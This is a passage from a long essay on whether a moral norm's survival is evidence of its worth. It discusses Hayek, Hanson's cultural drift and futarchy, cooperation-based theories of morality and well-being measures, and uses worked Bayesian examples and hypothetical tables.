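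None of these steps defines good as survival. Hayek denies that the results of group selection are "necessarily 'good'", and adds that cockroaches have also lasted a long time and have no moral value. *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* (2013) collects similar passages from his work. Hayek saw no reason to think that the selection of practices that fed more people had much to do with producing happiness, and he wrote in 1979 that man "has been civilized very much against his wishes." Scholars dispute how much of *The Fatal Conceit* is the work of its editor, W. W. Bartley, who prepared it for publication while Hayek was ill, but the 1979 text contains the same general argument.

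In *More Fatal Conceits*, Hanson points out that Hayek's conclusion matters because poverty and death are bad, which socialists also believe. He argues that Hayek really relies on economic theory and on the correlation between capitalism and wealth. Hanson also asks why Hayek should regard the modern drift towards socialism as a mistake. Cultural evolution produced that drift too, so anyone who trusts its results would need a reason to trust the older results more.

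*Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (Cato Unbound, 2009) sets out Timothy Sandefur's dilemma that Hayek either commits the naturalistic fallacy or has no grounds for criticising a designed order. Hayek seems to have a third option, because he can criticise a planned economy on the grounds that people will go hungry under it. But this criticism would be just as good if a committee had invented the market, so it doesn't depend on the market having arisen spontaneously.

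Hayek also defended liberal society as desirable, which is hard to reconcile with his view that evolution proceeds regardless of human wishes. *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* describes Viktor Vanberg's attempt to reconcile them. Vanberg argues that markets frustrate some desires that small groups satisfy well, such as the desire for solidarity, but satisfy others better, and that markets prevailed because people found life under them more attractive. If he is right, the survival of markets is relevant to their worth, because people chose them. *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* also raises the obvious objection that war decided many of the turning points. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, liberal institutions might have disappeared without becoming any less attractive to live under.

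In *The Evolution of the Market*, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that rules spread by making groups grow. A larger group might conquer a smaller one, but armies run on command, and a country with a badly planned economy can still have an efficient army. A growing population of farmers might enclose the land that hunters need. But if the farmers' neighbours live by hiring migrant workers, the farmers' growth will make labour cheaper and help the neighbours grow too.

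Sugden suggests that selection acts on rules, and that a rule survives if each person chooses to follow it when others do. For example, a fishing community may take up trade because every trader gains by it, even if the extra fishing eventually wipes out the fish. Sugden compares such rules to deadly viruses, which also replicate successfully in human populations. He thinks that markets probably do support larger populations, but that nobody can infer this from the fact that they evolved. Similarly, Norm B in the earlier example spread fastest even though its followers failed to replace themselves.

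James M. Buchanan, another economist, shared much of Hayek's outlook but rejected what he called "a faith in the beneficent working of the evolutionary process." In *Hayek and the Forces of History*, he argues that Hayek was wrong to extend his account of markets to the laws that govern them. Buyers and sellers can coordinate without a planner once they have laws about property and contract, but good laws won't necessarily arise the same way. Buchanan believed that people could deliberately construct and improve those laws. In 1982, he and other economists discussed an early draft of the book with Hayek. Some of the group worried that Hayek was making population size the measure of evolutionary success, an idea that the published version does not pursue.

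Whitman's *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (1998) defends Hayek against the charge that he resembles Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who insists that all is for the best. It cites Hayek's denials and adds that biological evolution doesn't produce perfectly adapted organisms, so a theory modelled on it need not imply perfect institutions. Denis's *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?* (2002) replies that the passages Whitman cites confirm the charge when read in context. Whitman seems right about what the theory implies, whatever Hayek believed. But an imperfect rule can still be better than whatever would replace it, so the argument that survival is evidence of worth can hold whether Whitman or Denis is right.

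### How harmful norms last

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), make the most detailed case against treating a norm's survival as evidence of its worth. They study "surplus moral constraints," prohibitions that people wrongly believe morality requires. Their examples include past condemnations of interracial marriage, homosexuality and lending money at interest. They then ask how such norms could last if they do so much harm.

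Some of these norms were once useful. Honour cultures, in which a man must answer an insult with violence, are common among herders in lawless areas, where a reputation for retaliation deters thieves. The settlers of the American South brought such a culture, and Southerners are still more likely than Northerners to respond violently to an insult, although they now have police and courts.

Other norms serve a minority. Colonial rulers in many countries designed criminal justice systems to protect their own property and suppress the population. After independence, the new elites often kept these systems because they benefited from them. Buchanan and Powell call such norms special interest adaptations. An ideology can protect these norms by hiding whom they serve, and poor people may accept the ideology partly because they could die in a failed revolt.

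A norm can also last after it has stopped serving anyone. Duelling persisted because a man who refused a challenge faced disgrace, even though most people, including most duellists, recognised how destructive it was. A pointless norm may also survive because it is tied to others that people value. For example, changing a norm that marks a group's identity may mean changing much else.

Some useless rules may have indirect benefits. American soldiers used to call parade-ground movements with no use in combat "monkey drills", and the usual explanation for them is that they teach immediate obedience. Buchanan and Powell suggest that some taboos work similarly by getting people used to following rules, including the rules that matter. They also admit that a cruel norm may be better than nothing in an unjust society. If unmarried mothers get no support, a norm that stigmatises them might on balance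 protect women in the long run, even though it harms those who break it.

Conservatives sometimes add that the parts of a society are so closely connected that removing one norm may undo the rest. Buchanan and Powell reply, drawing on the biologist Richard Lewontin, that selection can improve a complex system only if some parts can change without disrupting the others. If repealing the land rule would also ruin the village's marriages and harvests, then past improvements to single rules would have done similar damage, and selection could not have refined the rules one by one. A conservative therefore can't easily claim both that selection has finely tuned a tradition and that any change will wreck it.

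This reply is weaker against someone who thinks selection works on whole groups, because a successful group could spread its tightly connected rules as a set. But that process is slow, as the New Guinea estimate showed.

Buchanan and Powell accept that reformers should take the risk of unintended harm seriously, and recommend contained experiments. A government can permit assisted suicide under narrow conditions, or legalise gay marriage in some places first, and observe the results before going further. The village could allow sales of a few outlying fields for ten years. The villagers would learn far more about the land rule from such a trial than from the rule's age.

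### What survival is worth as evidence

Buchanan and Powell conclude that a norm's persistence isn't even prima facie evidence that it does any good. Their examples don't quite establish this. They show that bad norms can survive, but survival is still evidence of benefit if good norms survive more often. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, makes the condition exact:

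P(good | survived) = P(survived | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(survived | good) × P(good) + P(survived | bad) × P(bad)]

Here a norm is "good" if it benefits the people who live under it, and P(good) is the probability that a norm is good before considering whether it survived. Suppose 1,000 norms arise and half are good, so P(good) is 0.5. Over a century, 60% of the good norms and 30% of the bad ones survive, leaving 300 good norms and 150 bad ones. The probability that a surviving norm is good is therefore 300 out of 450, or 0.67, up from 0.5.

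Now suppose that rulers use force to protect bad norms, so that 60% of those survive too. The survivors are 300 good norms and 300 bad ones, so the probability that a surviving norm is good stays at 0.5, and survival is no evidence of a norm's worth. If force preserves 80% of the bad norms, the probability falls to 0.43, and survival is slight evidence against a norm's worth.

The result also depends on how common good norms were at the start. If 60% of good norms and 30% of bad ones survive, but only one new norm in five is good, a surviving norm has only a one in three chance of being good.

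If every bad norm has the same 30% chance of surviving each century, then the longer a norm has lasted, the better the evidence of its worth, as people usually assume. But the chances may differ. If a quarter of bad norms have powerful protectors and a 90% chance of surviving each century, while the rest have a 10% chance, the average survival rate in the first century is still 30%. In the second century it rises to 70%, because three quarters of the bad norms that remain are protected.

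| Centuries survived | Probability that the norm is good, if all bad norms are equally fragile | Probability that the norm is good, if a quarter of bad norms have protectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

In the last column, the fragile bad norms disappear early, and those that remain are the hardest to remove. A norm that has survived five centuries is then less likely to be good than a new one. Good norms may have protectors too, which would raise the figures again. So a norm's age is a poor guide to its worth without some idea of what kept it in place.

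A norm's survival is stronger evidence of its worth where people can criticise it freely and leave. If good and bad norms are equally common at first, and 60% of good ones but only 10% of bad ones survive a century under those conditions, the probability that a surviving norm is good is 0.86. Direct evidence of harm can quickly outweigh the presumption in favour of an old norm. Suppose a study would find serious harm from 80% of bad norms and, by mistake, from 10% of good ones. If a norm has a 0.67 probability of being good before the study, a finding of harm lowers that probability to 0.2.

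These survival rates are invented, and real ones would be difficult to estimate. Researchers would need a large sample of norms, including many that died out. They would have to sort the norms into good and bad by some criterion other than survival, then count how many of each survived. Survival can therefore be evidence of a norm's worth only if there is already another way to recognise worth.

### Survival as a means to other ends

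Hanson's own defence of what he calls Neo Social Darwinism avoids this difficulty because it doesn't treat survival as a sign of anything. It starts with X, which is whatever someone wants to promote long after they die. To do that, they have to promote things now that will last or lead to other things that last. Natural selection is our main account of what lasts, so people can use it to work out how to promote their X. Hanson adds that the people most likely to promote X later will be like those who want it now, so a common way to promote X is to help more such people evolve.

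Hume's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because the person's own goal supplies the "ought". Popper's objection doesn't apply either, as long as the person forecasting which norms will win is trying to preserve X and doesn't switch to whatever is winning.

Hanson admits that selection is only a means, but he thinks it will matter so much for most goals that evolving well will come to seem like an ultimate end, since people are bad at telling powerful means from ends. That is a reason for caution, because the choice that best promotes survival may not best serve the goal. Suppose the farmer gives the village as it is now, with its chapel and dialect, a value of 10. If nothing changes, it has a 20% chance of lasting a century, for an expected value of 2. If the village admits newcomers who learn the dialect, the farmer would value it at 7 and its chance would rise to 60%, for an expected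 value of 4.2. If it becomes a holiday resort, it has a 95% chance of lasting, but the farmer would value it at only 1, for an expected value of 0.95. The farmer should give up something for the sake of survival, but the option most likely to survive has the lowest expected value.

The argument also has less force for people who mostly value things in the present. A nurse who wants to relieve patients' pain doesn't need nursing to exist in 300 years for that to have mattered. Hanson compares people who want to promote things only now to a drug addict who seeks pleasure at the risk of dying within months. The comparison seems weak because the addict harms someone who will regret it and the nurse harms nobody. Hanson himself observes that few people care much about the future after they die, beyond its effects on their children and grandchildren.

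Hanson denies that his view obviously recommends war, racism or genocide. Aggression invites retaliation, its victims might have made better allies, and a culture may do well to keep its principles even when it could gain by breaking them. But he says he can't guarantee that his view will never recommend such things. Most people will find this a serious objection, because they oppose genocide for what it does to its victims, whether or not it would benefit the culture that commits it. They can still use the argument with opposition to genocide as their X, but then it gives them no reason to abandon that principle when breaking it would help their culture survive.

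In a poll of Hanson's followers on the social network X, only 10% favoured policy that resists Darwinian outcomes. The result has little bearing on whether his followers are right.

### Cultural drift

Hanson thinks the argument is urgent because modern culture has started to drift. For features of culture that vary only between large groups, such as shared norms about status and marriage, he says in *More Fatal Conceits* that the last few centuries have brought less variety, weaker selection, and faster change in both cultures and their environments. Selection has fewer alternatives to act on when there are fewer distinct cultures, and with less famine and war, a culture can adopt norms that weaken it and still survive. Changes therefore accumulate whether or not they help the culture last.

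*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk Hanson gave in 2024, reports that he attributes falling fertility to cultural drift. Modern culture would then be maladaptive in the sense that it reduces reproductive fitness. Hanson expects centuries of declining population and little innovation, while small, fertile groups such as the Amish and Mennonites, who he says double every twenty years, come to dominate. At that rate a group grows about a thousandfold in two centuries. But few groups grow that fast for that long, and one reader of the summary suggests that the Amish may change as they grow, with liberal groups splitting off.

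If selection has weakened, the survival of recent norms is weaker evidence that they are good. When almost every norm lasts a century, say 95% of good ones and 90% of bad ones, survival raises the probability that a norm is good only from 0.5 to 0.51. Hanson can therefore answer the question he put to Hayek by saying that older morals deserve more trust than new ones because they spread when selection was stronger. But selection was stronger partly because more people starved or died in wars, and those conditions could favour norms such as raiding as readily as norms that helped people live well.

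One question in the summary is from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace modern liberal culture, selection will have worked as usual. The losses of innovation and liberal values that Hanson fears are losses only to people who value those things. Hanson replies that the point is indeed to save what we value about our culture, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to keep a Christian one from replacing it. He also argues that the fall of a culture this global would probably cause widespread destruction. Both answers rely on values that people hold for reasons other than survival, as the argument from survival as a means must.

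Hanson develops these ideas further in *Directed Culture Trials* (October 2026), where he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. He begins *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, published the next day, by observing that individuals often have good reasons to indulge in delusions such as superstition and astrology. On the argument from means, preferring evolved morality to folk morality makes sense only for people whose own goals an evolved morality would advance.

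### Betting on policies

Hanson's favourite remedy for drift is futarchy, a form of government that he invented. Citizens choose a measure of how well the country is doing. For each proposed policy, traders bet on what the measure will be if the government adopts the policy and if it doesn't. The government adopts the policy if market prices indicate a better result with it than without it.

In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson suggests giving perhaps 30% of the weight in this measure to a long-term goal that a society could not reach if its civilisation collapsed. One example is the date when a million people live in space. The rest would go to things such as peace, income, respect and leisure. He wants the long-term goal to be sacred, because people tend to abandon ordinary goals that demand large sacrifices but may be proud to suffer for a sacred one.

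The choice of weight can determine which policies the government adopts. Suppose traders expect a policy to raise an index of ordinary goals by 2 points and lower an index of progress towards the space goal by 3. With a 30% weight on space, the policy changes the total by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, so the government adopts it. With a 50% weight, the change is −0.5, and the government rejects it. The markets forecast the changes of 2 and 3 points, but the citizens have to choose the weight, which they can't derive from any forecast.

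Nobody knows whether markets could forecast the effects of policy on culture. Hanson concedes that even the best experts have little idea how a government could most cheaply prevent a collapse, so he proposes practising on companies. He says that firms last less than 20 years on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mostly because their cultures go bad. He adds that two thirds of attempts to change a firm's culture fail. Traders could bet on how particular policies would affect measures of a firm's culture, and how changes in those measures would affect its share price. One reader explains the firms' decline more simply, saying that companies usually get onto the index partly through luck, which doesn't last.

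Hanson also tested whether people would choose a measure that could prevent collapse. For *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*, he ran 25 polls on X about 32 possible outcomes. Protecting freedoms came first. A million people living in space came 18th, population 19th, and fertility 20th. Response rates were unusually low, and people who answer Hanson's polls are unlikely to be typical of the public, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

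Respondents also chose a rate for discounting the future, and the median was 2.1% a year. At that rate, a benefit 100 years from now counts for about an eighth as much as the same benefit today, and one 200 years from now counts for less than 2% as much. Preventing a collapse two centuries away would therefore justify very little sacrifice now. Hanson concludes that futarchy would have no chance of fixing cultural drift without a large change in people's values.

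## Cooperation as the function by which norms are judged

Futarchy lets citizens choose the measure that policies should serve. Several philosophers and anthropologists think this choice is more constrained, because norms have a function. On their view, people developed moral rules to solve the problems of living together, so anyone can judge a rule by how well it does that, just as they can judge a roof by whether it keeps out the rain, whatever they think of its colour. If this view is right, norms can be judged by a standard other than bare survival or one side's favourite value.

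### A remedy for failures of altruism

The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed one version of this idea in his book *The Ethical Project*. Kitcher (2012) explains in *Précis of The Ethical Project* that early humans probably lived in mixed groups like those of chimpanzees and bonobos. Such groups depend on psychological altruism, the tendency to adjust one's wishes to what others seem to want without expecting anything in return. But this altruism breaks down when a reward is tempting enough or the other animal belongs to a rival coalition, and the group then has to spend a long time making peace. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures.

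On Kitcher's account, ethics began when people learned to stop themselves from doing things that would cause trouble. He thinks the first rules required members of small bands to share and not to attack one another. The evidence from the Palaeolithic is thin, so he often claims only that events could have gone this way.

Kitcher compares ethics with transport. People first built vehicles to travel more easily, but vehicles created a need for roads, signals and insurance. Engineers make progress by solving such problems, even though there is no perfect transport system for them to approach. In the same way, rules about sharing encouraged people to divide up their work, which gave them new ambitions. Ethics then had a second function, to widen what people could do with their lives. For Kitcher, ethical progress means fulfilling these functions more fully and efficiently. One of his examples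 is the change from an ancient law under which a man who killed another man's child had to lose his own child to one that punished the killer himself.

The two functions can conflict, since developing the talents of a few may leave others without enough. Kitcher allows that progress may harm some functions, but he doesn't count every gain as progress regardless of the losses. He proposes emphasizing the original function again, to give everyone an equal chance of a worthwhile life. He offers this only as a proposal, because he thinks there are no experts in ethics. So when the functions conflict, the ranking depends on priorities that people still have to decide together.

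### Moral beliefs as rough maps

Kitcher explains ethical truth in terms of progress. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, start instead from facts about which norms help people cooperate, and these facts hold whatever anyone believes. For a group of a given size and way of life, some sets of norms would produce large gains from cooperation and share them well enough to last. A moral maxim is true if it belongs to one of the best of these sets. There may be several such sets, but "do not be cruel" probably belongs to most of them.

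Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways people could come to hold true maxims. Children notice how their actions affect people they care about. Adults can see whether neighbours with other norms have helpful friends or are caught in a feud. And in the past, groups with better norms may have outcompeted others. People also have a selfish reason to get the maxims right, because they do better with fair partners, and the surest way to be chosen as a partner is often to be a good one.

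Sterelny and Fraser compare moral belief with ancient astronomy, which helped sailors navigate and farmers time the seasons even though its general theory of the heavens was badly wrong. Belief in witches had no comparable success, since burning witches never saved a crop. Moral beliefs are more like the astronomy, but they have an extra source of error, because people may lose friends by disagreeing with their neighbours about what is decent, whereas they lose little by disagreeing about the planets. Sterelny and Fraser also suspect that moral beliefs tracked cooperation better among egalitarian foragers than in the first states, where elites had more influence over what people believed.

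Judging norms by how well they support cooperation is more useful for ranking than a theory that approves of whatever norms exist, because it implies that many existing norms are mistaken. It also makes the worth of norms depend on human psychology. Sterelny and Fraser conjecture that if cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishment, people would have come to view cruelty differently. Someone who thinks cruelty would still have been wrong in that case must have a reason other than cooperation.

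### Seven values in 60 societies

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation makes the most testable claims. Curry derives seven kinds of cooperation from non-zero-sum games, interactions in which everyone can gain. Some are obvious, such as helping relatives and returning favours. Bravery and deference count as cooperation because rivals who display their strength, or give way to someone stronger, can settle a dispute without serious injury. Curry predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven as morally good.

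Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this in the survey of 60 societies that Smith used as evidence against wide moral variation. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from an archive of anthropologists' reports. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Another reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

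The readers' first judgements agreed moderately, with a score of 0.58 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, because the third reader had counted sharing of every kind. The readers then discussed their differences until they agreed, and ended up with 962 observations, of which 961 were favourable.

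| Behaviour | Favourable observations | Share of societies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 72% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign that the thief feared no one. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

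No society condemned these behaviours, which is impressive, but the method made approval easy to find. A passage that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as favourable. The figure for fairness also rests on only nine societies. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies, using software to count words associated with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, but the two studies share an author and an archive, so the second is not a fully independent check. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods, warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

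Critics doubt that cooperation covers the whole of morality. In comments published with Curry and colleagues' article, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite India's ban on killing cows, which they blame for overgrazing and hunger. Curry and colleagues reply that people may protect cows as members of the family, as symbols of their group, out of gratitude, or as signs of wealth. If the theory can explain one taboo in four ways, it is hard to see which norm could count against it.

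If all 60 societies in the survey approve of the same seven behaviours, their approval can't be used to rank them. People differ in which value they put first when values conflict. Confucius, for example, held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow what is right rather than their fathers. The survey did not measure such priorities, and the philosopher David Wong, another commentator, doubts that there is always a single correct way to settle them.

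### Two meanings of "function"

"Function" can mean the effect for which a trait was selected. Hearts make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive. "Function" can also mean the effect that users want. A stone's function can be to hold a door open because someone wants the door open, however the stone was formed.

The first meaning makes the ranking depend on fitness again. If Kelly was right that large marriage payments drove the Nuer to seize pasture, and if the payments spread for that reason, then seizing pasture was their function, and payments that led to more seizures would have served it better. Defenders can answer that they are ranking norms by cooperation, and that selection only explains how cooperation became the function. The distinction is fair, since a norm can help people cooperate without raising anyone's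 fitness. But selection has favoured plunder too, so a history of selection is no reason to rank norms by cooperation rather than by plunder. Similarly, people's taste for sugar probably spread because it led them to calories, but that is no reason to rank diets by how many calories they supply.

The second meaning avoids this problem, but someone who doesn't want the effect, such as a burglar faced with a good lock, needs a separate reason to care about it. Sterelny and Fraser lean towards this meaning when they say that true moral beliefs serve people's interests, which they note is a matter of utility, not fitness.

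Kitcher's definition covers both meanings. He holds that functions arise from problems, which people may recognise clearly, sense only vaguely, or not notice while natural selection acts on them. He requires a rule to last through a series of progressive changes, so one that lasts only because a tyrant enforces it would not qualify. The London Review of Books, in its review of his book, makes him sound closer to the argument from survival than he is by describing his view as one on which ethical beliefs are true if they survive human evolution and cultural development. His test therefore depends on what counts as progress, and so on which functions matter. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, question whether long-term progress of the kind Kitcher needs to answer Hume is likely.

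Kitcher replies to people who reject ethics altogether that the known alternative is the tense, restricted life of apes. This is a good reason to want some cooperative norms, because almost everyone would hate to live that way. But it helps much less in choosing between two societies, neither of which lives that way.

### A stable caste order

In a hypothetical district, 100 people would each harvest 10 sacks of grain a year if they farmed alone. Under a caste order, ten hereditary landowners direct the work of ninety labourers. Everyone knows their rank and duties, disputes are rare, and the canals are in good repair. Under an equal order, people share the harvest equally but lose some of it to arguments about who should do what.

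| | Sacks per landowner | Sacks per labourer | Total harvest | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming alone | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Caste order | 51 | 11 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Equal order | 14 | 14 | 1,400 | 400 |

The caste order ranks first by total gain from cooperation, although ninety people in a hundred would be better off under the equal order. Curry's list includes respect for superiors and for property, so it does not count against the caste order either. Curry and colleagues suggest that avoiding "unclean" castes may be a case of disgust helping to solve a cooperative problem. They are predicting what people will moralise, and the prediction may be correct. But a reader who used the theory to rank value systems would have to count that avoidance in the caste order's favour.

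Besides a large total, Sterelny and Fraser want norms that are "fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive to continue to cooperate." Yet the labourers have that incentive, because they get 11 sacks if they stay and 10 if they farm alone. If the landowners burned the crops of anyone who left, so that a leaver got only 5, labourers would have an incentive to stay even for 6. Sterelny and Fraser could rule out incentives that come from threats, and they clearly regard norms that serve exploitation as mistaken. But the offer of 11 sacks involved no threat, so to reject it they would need a standard of fair shares that goes beyond what keeps people cooperating.

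Defenders could also argue that oppression is inefficient, because resentful labourers work badly and landowners have to pay guards. That may often be true, and if so, the 1,500 in the table should be lower. But then the objection to caste would be that it wastes grain, and that objection would disappear if the landowners found cheaper guards.

Kitcher rejects rule by a repressive elite because it suppresses the conflicts that altruism failures cause without remedying the failures. The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, finds two possible functions of ethics in this argument. The first is to avoid such conflicts, which a ruler may achieve by frightening everyone into silence. The second is to take account of everyone's wishes for its own sake. The ruler fails at this, but the function already looks like a moral commitment.

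Buchanan thinks Kitcher treats the two functions as one because he imagines early bands in which every adult's help was essential. When anyone could threaten to stop cooperating, a band could keep the peace only by considering everyone. Once some people could safely ignore others, keeping the peace no longer required this. The two functions may never have fully coincided, since women in many premodern societies have had much less power than men. Buchanan allows that societies which took everyone's wishes seriously might have outcompeted the rest, but says that Kitcher doesn't make that argument. If he did, his case against caste would depend on such societies outcompeting the others.

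### A disciplined raiding band

The labourers at least belong to the group whose cooperation is in question. In a hypothetical band of 50 raiders, the members share their loot fairly, obey their captain, risk their lives for one another and never steal from a comrade. Each raider gains the equivalent of 4 sacks a year, while each of their 200 neighbours loses 3, so the band gains 200 sacks and the neighbours lose 600.

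The band is a model of cooperation when judged by what happens inside it. It would also do well on Curry and colleagues' coding guide, which listed favouring one's own group as cooperative and defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues predict that people will often treat harm to rivals in a conflict between groups as morally neutral. Turkana norms come close to this, since they encourage raids on other ethnic groups but not on fellow Turkana.

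Curry and colleagues have a reply, since they hold that people condemn cooperation only when it defeats some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves work loyally together to rob a bank. The raiders could have traded with their neighbours instead. Suppose trade would bring each of the 250 people a gain of 1 sack. Counting everyone, trade is far better, because it produces 250 sacks while raiding destroys 400. But the raiders would get only 50 sacks from trade, compared with 200 from raiding, so trade is the better form of cooperation only if the neighbours' losses count.

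The reply also fails if the neighbours have nothing to trade. In that case the raid doesn't undermine any larger cooperation, yet robbing them seems at least as bad as robbing merchants.

### Counting everyone affected

Kitcher would include neighbouring groups when judging how well a norm serves cooperation. He suggests that early bands first extended their rules to outsiders in order to trade with them, and he wants people today to extend the original ethical project to the whole species. There is some evidence for the link with trade. *Market exposure and human morality* (Enke) examines the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and finds that universalist moral values were more prominent where communities traded with one another and used money. The evidence that markets caused part of this association is only tentative.

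If trade did widen people's moral concern, that would explain why they came to protect useful strangers. Buchanan objects that concern based on trade gives no protection to people who can neither help nor threaten anyone. Self-interest also won't necessarily lead the rich to care about the world's poorest people, since the rich have been good at shielding themselves from the effects of inequality. Buchanan thinks people must decide whose wishes count before deciding how to reconcile them. Under the idea of human rights, everyone's wishes count, whether or not they have anything to offer.

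Kitcher's other argument is that an ethical proposal has to fit with a method for discussing it. He thinks a conversation among all human beings, each responsive to the others' wishes, would probably endorse equal chances for everyone. He doubts that anyone could find a workable method to go with an ideal that served only the privileged, or even a rule for deciding who the privileged are. But a caste order decides this by birth, and its landowners could settle disputes in a council of landowners. That arrangement is coherent, though unjust. Kitcher's conversation leads towards equality partly because he assumes from the start that everyone takes part.

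Neither meaning of "function" gives a reason to count the neighbours. Selection may have favoured concern for outsiders only where it was advantageous, and the people who use the raiders' norms are the raiders, who want loot. Counting the neighbours requires a further principle, that harm to them matters as much as harm to a member of the band. Many people accept that principle, and anyone who does can still use the research on cooperation to find out which norms serve everyone best. The ranking of trade above raiding then rests on the principle, not on the function.

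Equal concern in this sense still doesn't rank the equal order above the caste order. The total already includes the labourers' grain, with every sack counted equally, and the caste order leads by 1,500 sacks to 1,400. To rank the equal order higher, someone has to argue either that equal shares matter in themselves or that an extra sack does more for a labourer who has 11 than for a landowner who has 51. The second claim is about how much grain improves people's lives, and measuring how well they cooperate can't establish that.

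## Well-being as the yardstick

Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount to well-being, so an extra sack of grain raises a poor labourer's well-being more than a rich landowner's. On that assumption, in a move from the equal order to the caste order, each of the ten landowners would gain the equivalent of 1.87 doublings and each of the ninety labourers would lose the equivalent of 0.35. The gains total about 19 doublings and the losses about 31, so the equal order ranks higher, although it produces less grain.

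Someone who ranks value systems by how well people live under them gives a cruel norm no credit for lasting. But they have to decide what counts as living well, measure it in societies that disagree about it, and find a way to combine the measurements.

### Naroll's model nation

The anthropologist Raoul Naroll tried to do this in *The Moral Order* (1983). He thought that research on many societies could reveal a core of shared values, and that policymakers could use those values to decide which problems to tackle. He studied ten social and personal ills, including mental illness, divorce and child abuse, and concluded that they arise or get worse when something disrupts a person's "moralnet", the group that gives the person values and support.

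Naroll then scored the countries of the world on 12 measures, from income per head to combat deaths per head, to find a model nation. Wright (1984), in *Paradise Retained*, reports that Norway won, with the best average and the most evenly balanced scores of the four leading countries. Wright adds that its murder rate was a fifth of Sweden's. But Norway also had cheap hydroelectric power, which had helped pay for its welfare state, and in 1981 oil levies brought in about $1,000 per citizen. Its high scores are therefore weak evidence that other countries would do as well with Norwegian values.

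A more recent ranking gives a similar result. In *Successful societies*, Kenworthy compares 21 rich democracies on 12 indicators of well-being and averages each country's ranks, giving every indicator equal weight. Switzerland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands rank highest. Averaging ranks ignores the size of the gaps, so overtaking a country by a month of life expectancy improves the average as much as overtaking it by five years.

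The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven thinks the items and weights in indexes like Naroll's are arbitrary. His example in *Happy Life-Expectancy* (1996) is divorce, which Naroll's index included and others left out. Divorce can hurt children, but it also ends bad marriages. This is a serious problem for ranking value systems, because an index that counts divorce as harm favours systems that forbid it, whatever their marriages are like.

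### Living conditions and lives

Veenhoven's alternative is to judge a society by how long and how happily its members live. Researchers still don't know what people need as well as they know what grain needs, so he looks at how people's lives turn out, just as farmers judged soil by its harvests for centuries before anyone could analyse its minerals. His measure, happy life-expectancy, is a country's life expectancy multiplied by its average happiness on a scale from 0 to 1.

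In the early 1990s, happy life-expectancy was about 60 years in north-western Europe and below 35 in Africa. The 2024 figures given earlier show a similar gap, with about 63 years for Finland (82 × 0.77) and 24 for Chad (55 × 0.44). Across the 48 countries that Veenhoven studied, differences in wealth, freedom, education and tolerance accounted for 70% of the variation in happy life-expectancy. Income equality, state welfare and military dominance had no significant relationship with it. Veenhoven suggests that hardship can drive a society to conquer others, so a society that is bad to live in may still become dominant.

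Multiplying years of life by happiness also involves a judgement about their relative importance. A life of 80 years at a happiness of 0.5 counts the same as one of 50 years at 0.8, but people could reasonably prefer either.

Most countries record deaths reliably, and nobody's opinion affects life expectancy figures. But a country can keep people alive through expensive medicine without making their lives any better. Naroll also proposed suicide as an index of a culture's quality. Lester, in *Thwarting Disorientation and Suicide*, finds this idea consistent with modern worries about rising suicide rates. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Indicators of Livability of Societies* (2020), about 460 people per million killed themselves each year in Hungary around 1980, compared with 9 in the Philippines. But norms affect these rates directly. A strong taboo can prevent suicides without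 making anyone less miserable, and in traditional Japan suicide was sometimes a duty.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would measure well-being by capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat. Measuring capabilities captures this difference, which a record of meals would miss. But it requires a list of the capabilities that matter, and a monk who has vowed obedience may not think a wide choice of careers belongs on it.

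### Comparing answers across cultures

The *World Happiness Report* uses surveys that ask people to rate their lives on an imaginary ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. People in similar circumstances may choose different steps because they imagine different best lives, or because their culture discourages boasting.

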